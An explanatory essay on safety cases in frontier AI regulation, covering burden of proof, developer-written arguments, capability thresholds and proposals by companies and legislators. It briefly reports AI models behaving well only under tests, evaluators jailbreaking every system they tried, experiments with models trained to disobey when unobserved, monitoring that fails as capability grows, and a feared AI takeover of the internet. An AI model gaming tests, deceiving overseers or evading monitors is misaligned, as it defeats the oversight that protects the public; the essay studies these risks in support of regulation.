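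But clear rules are not always effective. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars met emissions limits in official tests but exceeded them on the road. An AI model could likewise behave well only under a prescribed test. A safety case would at least require the developer to defend the assumption that the model behaves the same way outside the test, though the reviewer would still have to notice a bad defence.

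Some specific duties are much less likely to go out of date. A duty to report serious incidents applies to a looped model as easily as to any other. Schuett and colleagues favour specific rules here partly because companies have commercial reasons to withhold information, and a vague duty to be transparent would let them do so. Schuett and colleagues would also borrow from established schemes for reporting software flaws, which protect researchers from retaliation, state what rewards are available, and let researchers publish a flaw after a set number of days. These practices work less well for flaws in models, since a developer may not know how to repair a flaw and publishing it could help attackers.

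Even a reporting duty has parts that go out of date. The Californian experts who wanted a shorter reporting window proposed changing a number but keeping the duty. Legislators may also have to revise the definition of an incident as AI agents cause problems in new ways. These are small changes compared with replacing a compute threshold that no longer tracks capability.

Advocates mostly answer the objections by proposing laws that combine goals with fixed rules. A law for Juniper might set an acceptable level of biological risk and require a safety case to show that the developer meets it. The same law could require incident reports within 48 hours and a specified level of security for the weights. It could also recognize technical standards as a way to meet the goal. In the EU, a company that follows certain officially commissioned standards is presumed to comply with the law. A similar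 arrangement would give Juniper's developer a predictable way to comply, and if the law let it depart from the standard, it could use a better method and justify it.

Such a presumption is risky when a standard has gone out of date, because a company could follow it, in good faith or bad, while its model became more dangerous. Schuett and colleagues suggest that regulators keep the power to decide whether following a standard is enough. A legislature could also give technical rules an expiry date, so that officials would have to review each one before renewing it. If they were too busy to do so, a rule that was still useful might lapse.

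## Why advocates want the developer to write the safety argument

Under goal-based regulation, somebody has to work out which tests and safeguards suit a particular system and explain why they are enough. A regulator or a public institute could do this. Advocates of safety cases want the developer to do it, for four reasons:

1. The developer holds the information about its system.
2. It employs the experts who can interpret that information.
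3. It can gather new evidence most cheaply.
4. It creates the risk, so it should carry the burden of proof, meaning that it should lose if nobody can establish whether the system is safe enough.

The reasons based on information, expertise and cost are about efficiency, so they would no longer apply if an outsider could do the work better for less money. The fairness argument, that the developer should do the work because it creates the risk, would still apply even if the developer was bad at the job.

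### Information, expertise and cost

The developer of Juniper, the invented chatbot from earlier sections, knows what data it used, which safeguards it tried and dropped, and how early versions behaved. A regulator knows only what the company tells it or what it can find out by testing. Buhl and colleagues add that developers learn things earlier than regulators, and that some of their knowledge is tacit, so they would struggle to pass it on even if the law required them to. An engineer may sense that a test result is wrong without being able to write down why.

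Developers also have an advantage in expertise. A regulator with a full copy of Juniper's training records would still need people who could interpret them. Buhl and colleagues think such people naturally gather at the leading companies, although several governments have set up institutes to build their own expertise.

A developer can gather evidence about its model more easily than a public body can, and this matters most when a reviewer asks a new question. If she wants to know whether Juniper refuses dangerous requests as reliably in Welsh as in English, the company's staff can probably find out that afternoon. A public body would first have to arrange access to the model, and perhaps to earlier versions that the company never released.

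The fairness argument doesn't depend on any of this. Juniper's developer collects the subscription fees, while people who have never used the chatbot would be among the victims of an attack. It seems fair that the company should pay to find out how likely such an attack is, much as Lord Robens thought that those who create risks at work should be mainly responsible for controlling them.

### When the reasons favour different authors

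Suppose a company with 30 employees, only one of whom knows much about computer security, trains a model that might help with cyberattacks. Britain's AISI could almost certainly test the model better than the company could. AISI's budget is about $80 million a year, judging by WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), which puts the budget of its American counterpart at about $10 million, an eighth of AISI's.

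AISI has also tested other companies' systems. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, AISI's testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried, but the quality of the protection varied widely. The time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. AISI could therefore tell the small company that its safeguards were unusually weak, which the company might not discover by testing only its own model.

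In this case, it is more efficient to let AISI run the tests, but it is still fairer to make the company pay for them and wait if the results are inconclusive. A law can do both. British car owners are responsible for keeping their cars roadworthy, but an authorised garage carries out the annual test at the owner's expense. Gathering the evidence and bearing the consequences when it is inconclusive are therefore separate duties, though advocates often treat them as one.

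Another reason not to have a public institute write the whole safety case is that the state would be checking its own work. If AISI argued that Juniper was safe, a regulator in the same government agreed, and both were wrong, the state would share the blame. AISI has been careful to avoid that position. Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* quotes AISI's statement that it would not designate any system as "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions.

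The developer is also not always the only company creating the risk. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic told British MPs that they do not always control their models when another company hosts them. The host may know who is using the model and for what, while the developer knows how it was trained, so neither could write a complete safety case alone. A legislature could make each company the duty holder for the part it controls, but it would also have to require them to share information.

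### When planning should sit with the firm

Research on regulation contains a more general form of the efficiency argument. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) divide a firm's activities into planning, acting and output, and ask at which stage the government should intervene. Technology-based regulation prescribes how firms act. Performance-based regulation limits their output, including harmful by-products such as pollution. Management-based regulation requires firms to plan how to achieve a public goal, but largely lets them decide what the plan contains.

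American meat inspection shows why a government might choose to regulate planning. Inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff", which does not reliably detect microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry processors to analyse hazards themselves. A firm must identify how food could become unsafe at each stage, find the "critical control points" where it can eliminate or reduce the danger, and set a limit at each one. It must also check that it stays within the limits, correct any breach and keep records. The department's inspectors can examine the plan and the records and take their own samples.

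Coglianese and Lazer think the best approach depends on how easily the government can measure the outcome and how similar the firms are. They count firms as similar when the firms operate in much the same way and their technology stays fairly stable.

| | Similar firms, stable technology | Varied firms or changing technology |
|---|---|---|
| The government can measure the outcome cheaply | Technology-based or performance-based rules | Performance-based rules |
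| The government cannot measure the outcome cheaply | Technology-based rules | Management-based rules |

Frontier AI belongs in the bottom right. Nobody can measure the yearly probability of a rare catastrophe the way an inspector measures smoke from a chimney, and the technology changes from one model to the next. Coglianese and Lazer also give a reason to regulate planning besides saving the government money. A firm may never look for a danger because it expects the search to cost more than it would gain. If the firm is required to plan, it has to look, and it may then find improvements that benefit both itself and the public. This fits the experience of the offshore companies that found risks they could reduce while writing their safety cases.

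But a safety case is more demanding than most management-based rules. American meat processors do not need advance approval for their plans. Massachusetts requires large users of toxic chemicals to plan to use less of them and to have a state-authorised planner certify the plan, but it does not require them to carry it out. A safety case must show that the developer has achieved an outcome. It is most attractive where the government cannot measure that outcome, so the developer's argument has to take the place of the measurement.

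This makes the firm's honesty very important, and Coglianese and Lazer do not take it for granted. They assume that firms generally know better than the government how to achieve public goals, but lack the motivation to pay for them or to reveal what they know. Unless regulators can get firms to take the public's interests seriously when planning, and then to follow the plans, firms will probably not do anything costly. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, conclude that such strategies can help, but that the results are unlikely to be large or reliable enough for them to be society's main form of environmental protection. AI regulators have the same reason to want some fixed rules and tests of their own alongside the developer's argument.

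### Affirmative safety

The central proposal in *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) is to put the burden of proof on developers of high-risk AI. A developer would have to present evidence that its activities keep certain risks below limits set by a regulator. Showing that it had partly reduced some of the risks would not be enough.

The regulator would choose the kinds of risk and the limit for each. For illustration, Wasil and colleagues suggest a limit of 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of control over AI systems, 1 in 10,000 for serious misinformation, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. They do not say whether these limits apply to each system, each developer or each year, which makes a large difference. If companies released 100 systems over a decade, and each had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of enabling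 a biological catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 1 in 1,000.

Wasil and colleagues describe more specific kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence concerns what a model does. In a "sandwiching" experiment, for example, a novice helps train a model on a task, and an expert then checks whether the model learned to do it correctly or only to give answers the novice would believe. Cognitive evidence concerns what happens inside the model. Testers could train some models to follow instructions honestly and others to disobey when they infer that nobody is paying attention, then select cases in which all of them behave identically. If a developer's tools could still identify the deceptive models, the developer would have some reason to trust those tools on a new model. Developmental evidence concerns the training process, and might one day include mathematical proofs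 that a method of building models gives them certain safety properties. Wasil and colleagues also include operational evidence, such as good information security, a strong safety culture and the ability to respond to emergencies.

Advocates emphasise cognitive evidence because they regard poor understanding as a source of risk in itself. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the Challenger space shuttle, which broke up in 1986. Hot gas had damaged the seals of its booster rockets on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and Feynman argued that this did not guarantee the next flight would be safe unless engineers completely understood the damage. Likewise, Juniper's developer could not argue that the chatbot was safe merely because nobody had yet misused it.

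But much of this evidence did not exist when Wasil and colleagues were writing. They acknowledge that research on the inner workings of models had not yet produced a finding that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, and that frontier systems had few formal guarantees. A regulator who insisted on strong cognitive evidence would have had to refuse any system that could not be shown to be safe from its behaviour alone. Wasil and colleagues would presumably accept that result, since they hold that developers should have to show safety even when it is difficult.

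### A decision with inconclusive evidence

Suppose Juniper's developer runs a trial to find out whether the chatbot helps beginners in a laboratory. Forty volunteers attempt a harmless procedure that resembles one step in making a biological weapon. Five of the 20 who can use Juniper succeed, compared with two of the 20 who have only a search engine.

Juniper appears to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, but the trial is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −8 to +38 points. The chatbot may not help at all, or it may more than quadruple a beginner's chance of success. The regulator considers any increase above 10 points unacceptable.

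The evidence cannot show whether Juniper exceeds the limit, so the chatbot's release depends on who has the burden of proof. The company may release it if the regulator has to prove that it exceeds the limit, but not if the company has to prove that it stays within the limit.

The burden of proof also affects how much evidence a company collects. If the regulator has to prove danger, the company benefits from running a small trial, because small trials rarely prove anything, but it needs a larger one if it has to prove safety itself. For example, if seven people succeeded in each of two groups of 70, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates would be just below 10 percentage points.

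The companies' promises have mostly left the government with the burden of proving that a model is dangerous. TVN24 reports that Anthropic's representative told MPs the company would withdraw a model if British intelligence agencies or AISI presented convincing evidence that it was dangerous. OpenAI's representative said his company would treat such a warning as a top priority and could halt the training or deployment of a model it controlled. These promises are worthwhile, but none of the agencies could present convincing evidence from the 40-person trial.

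If the company must prove safety and Juniper is in fact harmless, the public goes without a useful product while the company runs a larger trial. Advocates can reply that a regulator can end a delay but cannot undo an attack that has killed thousands of people. This reply is weaker when the delay is itself dangerous, as it might be if hospitals needed the system to find security flaws before criminals did.

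### When the reviewer knows less than the author

The main objection to having developers write safety cases is that if only the developer knows enough to write the argument, a reviewer may be unable to tell whether it is any good. The developer also makes money if the answer is favourable.

An author can exploit this without falsifying anything. Suppose Juniper exceeds the regulator's limit, but each trial has a one in four chance of producing a reassuring result. A company that runs three trials then has a 58% chance of getting at least one reassuring result, and it could include only that one in its safety case and describe the trial truthfully.

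The presumption that a system is unsafe offers some protection. A reviewer who knew about all three trials could demand the results and treat a refusal as a bad sign. But she cannot hold missing evidence against the company unless she knows it exists. Buhl and colleagues point out that this problem may worsen over time, because regulators who no longer have to specify adequate safety practices may develop less expertise of their own and rely more on the companies.

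Developers do not always reach the most profitable conclusion. In October 2026 OpenAI's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa told MPs that the company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not refuse enough requests and its alignment had not progressed enough (LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*). At the end of November, Anthropic said it was delaying the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to make it safer. Both decisions were presumably expensive. But the companies made them while politicians and the press were watching closely, and outsiders learn that a company has held back a model only if it chooses to tell them. A regulator needs to know how often a company releases a model that it should have held back, and cannot learn that from these examples.

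### Access, verification, evaluators and whistleblowers

Reformers propose several ways to narrow the gap between author and reviewer. The example of the three trials helps show what each would add.

A legal right of access to models would let a public body run a fourth trial without the company's permission. British testers currently depend on voluntary cooperation. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that regulators can neither test AI systems before release nor block the release of those that pose unacceptable risks. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. The government replied that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.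 A legal right of access would make testing less dependent on companies' cooperation, but a tester with access only to the finished model might still never learn about the earlier trials.

Independent verifiers could examine the company's records as well as its model. If the safety case described one trial with 40 volunteers and the accounts showed payments to 120, an auditor could ask about the other 80. If the company chooses the auditor, however, she has a reason not to ask, because she may want to be hired again. Coglianese and Lazer mention an American experiment in which the Environmental Protection Agency used outside auditors, including engineers employed by insurers, to check chemical plants. An insurer has a better incentive, since it may have to pay for an accident, but that incentive weakens when the possible damage exceeds what any insurer could cover.

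Embedded evaluators would work inside the company and could see the trials as they happened. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for them to have "employee-like access", and Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to the idea. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, welcomed the commitment but says the companies are not providing the full access they promised. He says this is because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect, which makes full access expensive and annoying. An evaluator who can attend meetings but cannot read the training records would be of limited help to a reviewer. Evaluators might also come to think like the colleagues they sit beside, so a regulator would have reason to rotate them.

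Whistleblower protection would help employees who already know about all three trials. Former employees told the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that commercial pressures, contractual restrictions and financial disincentives can discourage staff from raising concerns. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees some signs that large majorities in the new US Congress might support protection for AI staff, though he calls this less clear than the support for other measures. Protection requires little from a regulator, but it works only if somebody notices a problem and decides to speak, which won't happen if everyone in the company shares the same mistaken belief.

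None of these measures would require the regulator to know the system as well as its developer does. A reviewer who has some independent test results and a fair chance of hearing about anything the company left out can catch many kinds of selective reporting, but she would still struggle to catch an honest error that all the company's experts had missed.

### What the Commons committee recommends

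In *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee objects to relying on voluntary cooperation because it guarantees neither access to models before release nor any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. According to a summary by the Society for Computers & Law, the MPs found that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them.

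The committee wants to require companies to assess the safety of high-risk systems before deploying them, and wants independent scrutiny of each assessment. Developers would have to support their safety claims with evidence, give independent evaluators meaningful access, and reassess a system after any material change in its capabilities, safeguards or use. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits.

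The law contains most of the parts of a safety case. The ministers' limits would serve as objectives, and the rule on reassessment would tie each assessment to an operational context. But a duty to substantiate safety claims is weaker if the developer can choose the claims. Juniper's developer could claim only that the chatbot refuses 99.5% of dangerous requests, and prove it, without showing that this was safe enough. The law would close this gap if it required the developer to argue in every assessment that the system stayed within the ministers' limits.

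It is also unclear who would carry the burden of proof. SCL describes a regulator that can delay or prohibit deployment, rather than a rule that every deployment needs approval. A developer with a weak assessment could therefore go ahead unless the regulator intervened. In the 40-person trial example, the outcome would depend on whether the regulator could prohibit Juniper simply because the evidence was inconclusive.

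### What Amodei's essays propose

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. He feared that within as little as six months an AI-led swarm might be able to seize control of the whole internet, according to LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI, committee warns*. He set out a three-part plan, which the news agency ANI reported as embedded outside evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The plan did not require a developer to argue that its system was safe enough, as a safety case does, though embedded evaluators would make such an argument easier to check.

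The second essay, in November, came closer. Common Dreams lists five main proposals.

| Proposal | How it relates to a safety case |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments before a company trains or internally deploys an advanced model | Amounts to a safety case if the company must argue that the risk is below a set limit |
| Independent testing, with government power to block unsafe models | Testing, which could supply evidence for a safety case |
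| Embedded evaluators with employee-like access | A check on the author |
| A possible waiting period before a powerful model helps to develop its successors | A prescriptive rule |
| Safety thresholds that a company must meet before advancing its models further | The objective of a safety case, without the argument |

Combining the risk assessments with the thresholds would produce something very like a safety case. The company would have to assess the risk before going ahead, and the assessment would have to meet a standard. Amodei also wants independent audits of the assessments. Mowshowitz supports this but asks who would carry out the audits and who would decide what an adequate assessment contains. He doubts that anyone could specify a report that a determined company would struggle to game.

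Amodei had asked for less earlier in the year. In the policy framework that accompanied his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic called for outside testing in four areas, including cybersecurity and biological weapons, and for an agency with the power to block models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the largest developers would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire at least one independent evaluator. A twice-yearly report is no substitute for a safety case, which has to support a particular decision before anyone makes it.

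Critics doubt that Anthropic will push for the stronger version. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a policy organisation, wrote on social media that he agreed with much of the November essay, but noted that the only federal bill the company had supported was October's draft, which leaves the burden of proof with the government. Amodei has since said he intends to make advocating for his five principles one of his top priorities as chief executive.

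Common Dreams also reports a criticism from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group. They argue that regulating models case by case cannot work, because neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. They say companies could continue to behave dangerously with the government's apparent approval. If they are right about the science, the effect of regulation depends on who has the burden of proof. A government that had to find a model dangerous before blocking it would have to let nearly all models through. Requiring proof of safety would instead force it to stop many models, including some harmless ones, and it would come under heavy pressure to accept weaker proof.

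## Using safety cases to justify capability thresholds

For now, developers mostly decide for themselves how much protection each model needs, using their safety frameworks. A framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. The company tests each new model and, if the model has reached a threshold, has to put the safeguards in place before going further.

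OpenAI's framework, which METR quotes in its comparison of these policies, has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each main kind of risk. A model reaches High for biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model, and for a Critical model it must also have them during development.

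METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish frameworks of this kind. Four more have joined since. By December 2025, METR counted 12 published frameworks. Nine set capability thresholds, all 12 included commitments to some safeguards for deployed models, and eight described conditions for halting development. The signatories also agreed to explain how they chose their thresholds, and advocates think safety cases are especially useful for this.

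### What following a framework leaves unproved

Suppose the developer of Juniper, the invented chatbot from earlier sections, has promised stronger safeguards for any model that raises a beginner's chance of success in a laboratory test by at least 10 percentage points. Juniper raises it by nine points, so the company releases it without them. The company has followed its framework, but it needs two further claims before it can conclude that the risk is acceptable:

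- The threshold is in the right place, so a model below it is safe enough without the stronger safeguards.
- The safeguards are good enough, so a model above the threshold is safe enough with them.

Suppose a rival's model raises the chance of success by 15 points, and the rival adds safeguards that stop nine attackers in ten. Averaged over all attackers, that model raises the chance by 1.5 points. Juniper, which is less capable, raises it by six times as much because its developer set the threshold too high. The rival's 1.5-point figure may be too low, though, because attackers who get past the safeguards are probably more skilled or persistent than those who don't, and therefore more likely to succeed.

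Companies put their thresholds in different places. OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta's framework, in the version that METR compared, bases its threshold on how far a model would "uniquely" enable an attack. If Juniper gave beginners substantial help with a known pathogen, but a competitor's chatbot already gave just as much, Juniper would cross OpenAI's threshold but arguably not Meta's, because an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. Two companies could therefore follow their frameworks faithfully and treat identical models differently, in which case at least one threshold would be too lax or too strict.

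Companies also differ in how closely they tie their thresholds to harm. Google DeepMind's first threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale". xAI relies heavily on benchmark scores. A benchmark score is easy to check, but the company has to explain why that score marks the start of serious danger. A threshold based on expected harm needs less of that explanation but is harder to check, because no test measures expected harm directly.

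### What a safety case adds to a framework

Buhl and colleagues describe three roles for safety cases alongside frameworks. A developer can use a safety case to document that it followed its framework for a particular system. The developer can make its framework more flexible by promising that its safeguards will be "sufficient to prevent unacceptable risk" without naming them years in advance. Finally, writing a safety case can make the developer defend the framework itself, including the assumption that systems below the thresholds are safe enough.

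A good checklist could provide much of the documentation. The extra flexibility of a goal-based safety case is more valuable, but it is risky unless someone makes the developer defend its choices. A company that promises only "sufficient" safeguards commits itself to very little if it never has to argue that they are sufficient.

*Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025), published through AISI, argues that safety cases can help companies carry out the Seoul commitments. A framework sets conditions for frontier systems in general, so to carry it out, a company has to show that each particular system is safe. A safety case lets the company show this in a form that others can assess. Buhl and colleagues explain the reasoning in an accompanying post.

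The post also describes how a company could use the safety case after release. If someone publishes a jailbreak on social media, the company's response team can check whether the safety case already accounted for it and decide whether the existing safeguards are enough.

This reasoning explains why a company needs an argument about each system, but the argument could still be too narrow. If "safe" means only that Juniper meets the conditions in the company's framework, even a perfect safety case would not reveal that a threshold was badly set, so the top claim has to be about risk, as Buhl and colleagues want.

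The AISI researchers also say that nobody can yet write "full and correct safety cases" for frontier AI. The open problems they list include how to specify the top claim and how far evaluation results generalise. Both affect thresholds, because a company cannot show that a threshold is in the right place without knowing what level of risk it is aiming for and what a test score implies about real attacks.

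### The weapons thresholds for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Opus 5 defines both. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind.

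Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities. Treating a model as having a capability does not require establishing that it does. Anthropic had found it hard to say with full confidence whether Opus 5 passed CB-1, so it assumed that the model did. Such an assumption is sound in a safety case because an error would only lead the company to add unnecessary safeguards.

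The CB-2 finding for Opus 5.5 depends on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, which was released three weeks earlier and which Anthropic had judged to fall short of CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the evaluations, and it did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2. A full safety case would need at least the five claims below.

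| Claim | Anthropic's support in the executive summary | What a full safety case would add |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 | Weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying | Evidence that the weaknesses are real and would stop a weapons team |
| Opus 5.5 falls short too | Similar results, and several of the same weaknesses | Evidence on the remaining weaknesses |
| The tests drew out both models' full abilities | None stated | Results with more computation and better prompting |
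| A model below CB-2 needs only the CB-1 safeguards | None stated | An estimate of how much a model just below CB-2 would help experts |
| The CB-1 safeguards are good enough | Anthropic already uses them on two other models | A limit on risk, and evidence that the safeguards keep within it |

The best-supported claim in the summary is that Opus 5.5 resembles Mythos 5.1. But comparing each model with the last one can mislead. Suppose a score of 100 marks CB-2, and four successive models score 85, 91, 97 and 103. Each differs only modestly from the one before, so a company that made no other comparison would pass all four. Anthropic reduces this danger by also checking for specific weaknesses, but if the judgement about Mythos 5.1 was wrong, the judgement about Opus 5.5 is probably wrong too.

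In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic holds the earlier judgement "with some uncertainty". An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but criticises the evidence. The reviewers think that the expert evaluations may have involved fewer than ten people, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. They also estimate that, in an automated test of RNA sequence design, human participants had two to ten times Mythos 5.1's resources. If Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same limited resources, it could have underestimated both models, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

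The reviewers were also concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risk. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the evaluators who tested that model before release. But METR (2026) used five tasks over ten business days to assess whether Opus 5.5 would speed up AI research. It did not try to verify whether the model complied with any of Anthropic's thresholds, and its results provide no evidence about weapons.

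The claim about safeguards needs the most work. For Opus 5, Anthropic listed classifiers that check requests in real time, controls on who can bypass them, rewards for people who report flaws, rapid responses to jailbreaks, and security against theft of the weights. It believed these made the risk of catastrophe "low but still not negligible", and referred readers to its latest Risk Report for the reasons. A regulator would still have to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

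Opus 5.5 has the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards after release. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false positives, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Suppose the classifiers had been blocking 1,000 requests a day, ten of them from real attackers. After the cut they would block 150, which might include all ten of the attackers' requests or none. A safety case for Opus 5.5 would have to specify which settings it relies on and show how many dangerous requests those settings catch.

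The definition of CB-2 also does not show that the threshold is in the right place. A model just below the threshold might be unable to replace a world-leading specialist but still save several months of work for a team that already has one. The classifiers would obstruct that team too, so the risk could still be acceptable, but Anthropic would have to argue for this separately.

### What companies and laws require developers to justify

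Anthropic's Risk Reports come closer to a safety case than its system cards do. Each report covers all of the company's models at the time and explains how their capabilities, the threats and the safeguards fit together. The August 2026 *Risk Report* makes eight numbered claims in its section on misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer did not intend), and divides several of them into smaller ones. The claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that Anthropic has considered enough threats. Critics can therefore say exactly which claim they reject.

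Anthropic uses a new model's system card to explain how the model changes the most recent report, rather than writing a new report for every model, so a reader must combine two documents and judge whether the old argument still applies. The report's conclusion may also differ from that of a safety case. In its February report, Anthropic made a "risk-benefit determination" after discussing the benefits of its own operation as a frontier AI company. A company that counts its own operation as a benefit can justify more risk than a regulator with a fixed limit would allow.

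Google DeepMind sets its thresholds by identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then finding the smallest set of capabilities a model would need for each. Reviewers can then examine the reason for a threshold's position. Version 3.0 of the framework, from September 2025, also provides for a safety case review before the external launch of a model that has reached a relevant threshold. The company has to defend its safeguards in this review. A model below every threshold does not trigger the review, although a misplaced threshold would do the most harm in such cases.

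The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires more than the American state laws do. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the Code to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must also send the EU's AI Office a model report with a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, and describe foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. These requirements come very close to requiring a safety case that lists its main defeaters, though companies can still structure the argument as they like.

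California's SB 53 requires developers to have frameworks that describe how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, but a company could accurately describe a badly chosen threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy. The law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies the power to verify companies' claims. On this view, California has postponed deciding what justification is good enough until officials know more.

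New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. Illinois's annual compliance audits, required from 2028, should give outsiders better evidence that companies follow their frameworks. But an auditor who checks only compliance would have no reason to object to Juniper's 10-point threshold.

The legal documents may also leave out some of a company's reasoning. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies only the relevant parts of the company's main framework, and some of OpenAI's internal practices go further than the law requires. A regulator might therefore need more than this document to understand why OpenAI set its thresholds where it did.

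### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman used *People must remain in control of the future* to propose industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before their models passed each threshold, and the limits could change as safeguards improved. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), Altman and Brockman warned that even a system that follows human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding.

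At the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that it could reliably monitor its model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests deciding when a model has reached a threshold by using perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text, together with other evaluations. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower figure means better prediction.

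Perplexity is usually calculated by raising *e* to the model's average surprise per token, where surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The result depends on how a company divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total surprise of 300. If one company divides the passage into 200 tokens, its model's average surprise is 1.5 and its perplexity is about 4.5. If the other divides it into 250 tokens, the average is 1.2 and the perplexity is about 3.3. Only the first model would exceed a shared threshold of 4, unless the companies agreed on a common way of measuring perplexity.

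OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to the Greek technology outlet Infocom, which cites TechCrunch. OpenAI has published figures for its own models, but they come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. Missing the gains from reasoning is the more serious problem, as it already is for compute thresholds, and is presumably why OpenAI also wants other evaluations.

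The proposal would require developers to argue that their safeguards are good enough, but it does less to justify where the thresholds are set. OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable, which supports having a threshold. Setting one would require evidence of the perplexity at which monitoring starts to fail, and two models with the same perplexity might differ in how well they can be monitored.

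The text also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play. OpenAI wants common standards partly because, in September, it put itself at a competitive disadvantage by pausing training and testing of its most capable models without knowing whether its rivals were being as careful. That is a good reason for shared thresholds, and also for not leaving enforcement to the companies, because the first to decide that its own safeguards were inadequate would lose business.

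### When a company rewrites its thresholds

A company that sets its own thresholds can also change them. Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, a summary of part of a later system card, describes less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out, more emphasis on assessing overall risk, and regular Risk Reports. Semafor reported that the company had also dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

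The new policy brought Anthropic closer to safety cases in one respect, because an overall assessment of risk needs an argument, while the argument behind a pass-or-fail threshold can go unstated. Binary decisions had also become hard to defend, as Anthropic's uncertainty about CB-1 shows. But a safety case regime requires a developer to stop if it cannot make its argument, and Anthropic weakened that consequence by giving up its pledge to pause.

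Anthropic has since changed the wording of CB-2 as well, calling the change a clarification. Under version 2.2 of the policy, the higher weapons threshold covered a model that could substantially uplift a moderately resourced state programme with its own experts, such as by greatly accelerating its existing work. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that version 3.3 replaced a description based on helping moderately resourced teams backed by experts. The new test is whether the model could substitute for a world-leading specialist throughout the development of a novel weapon.

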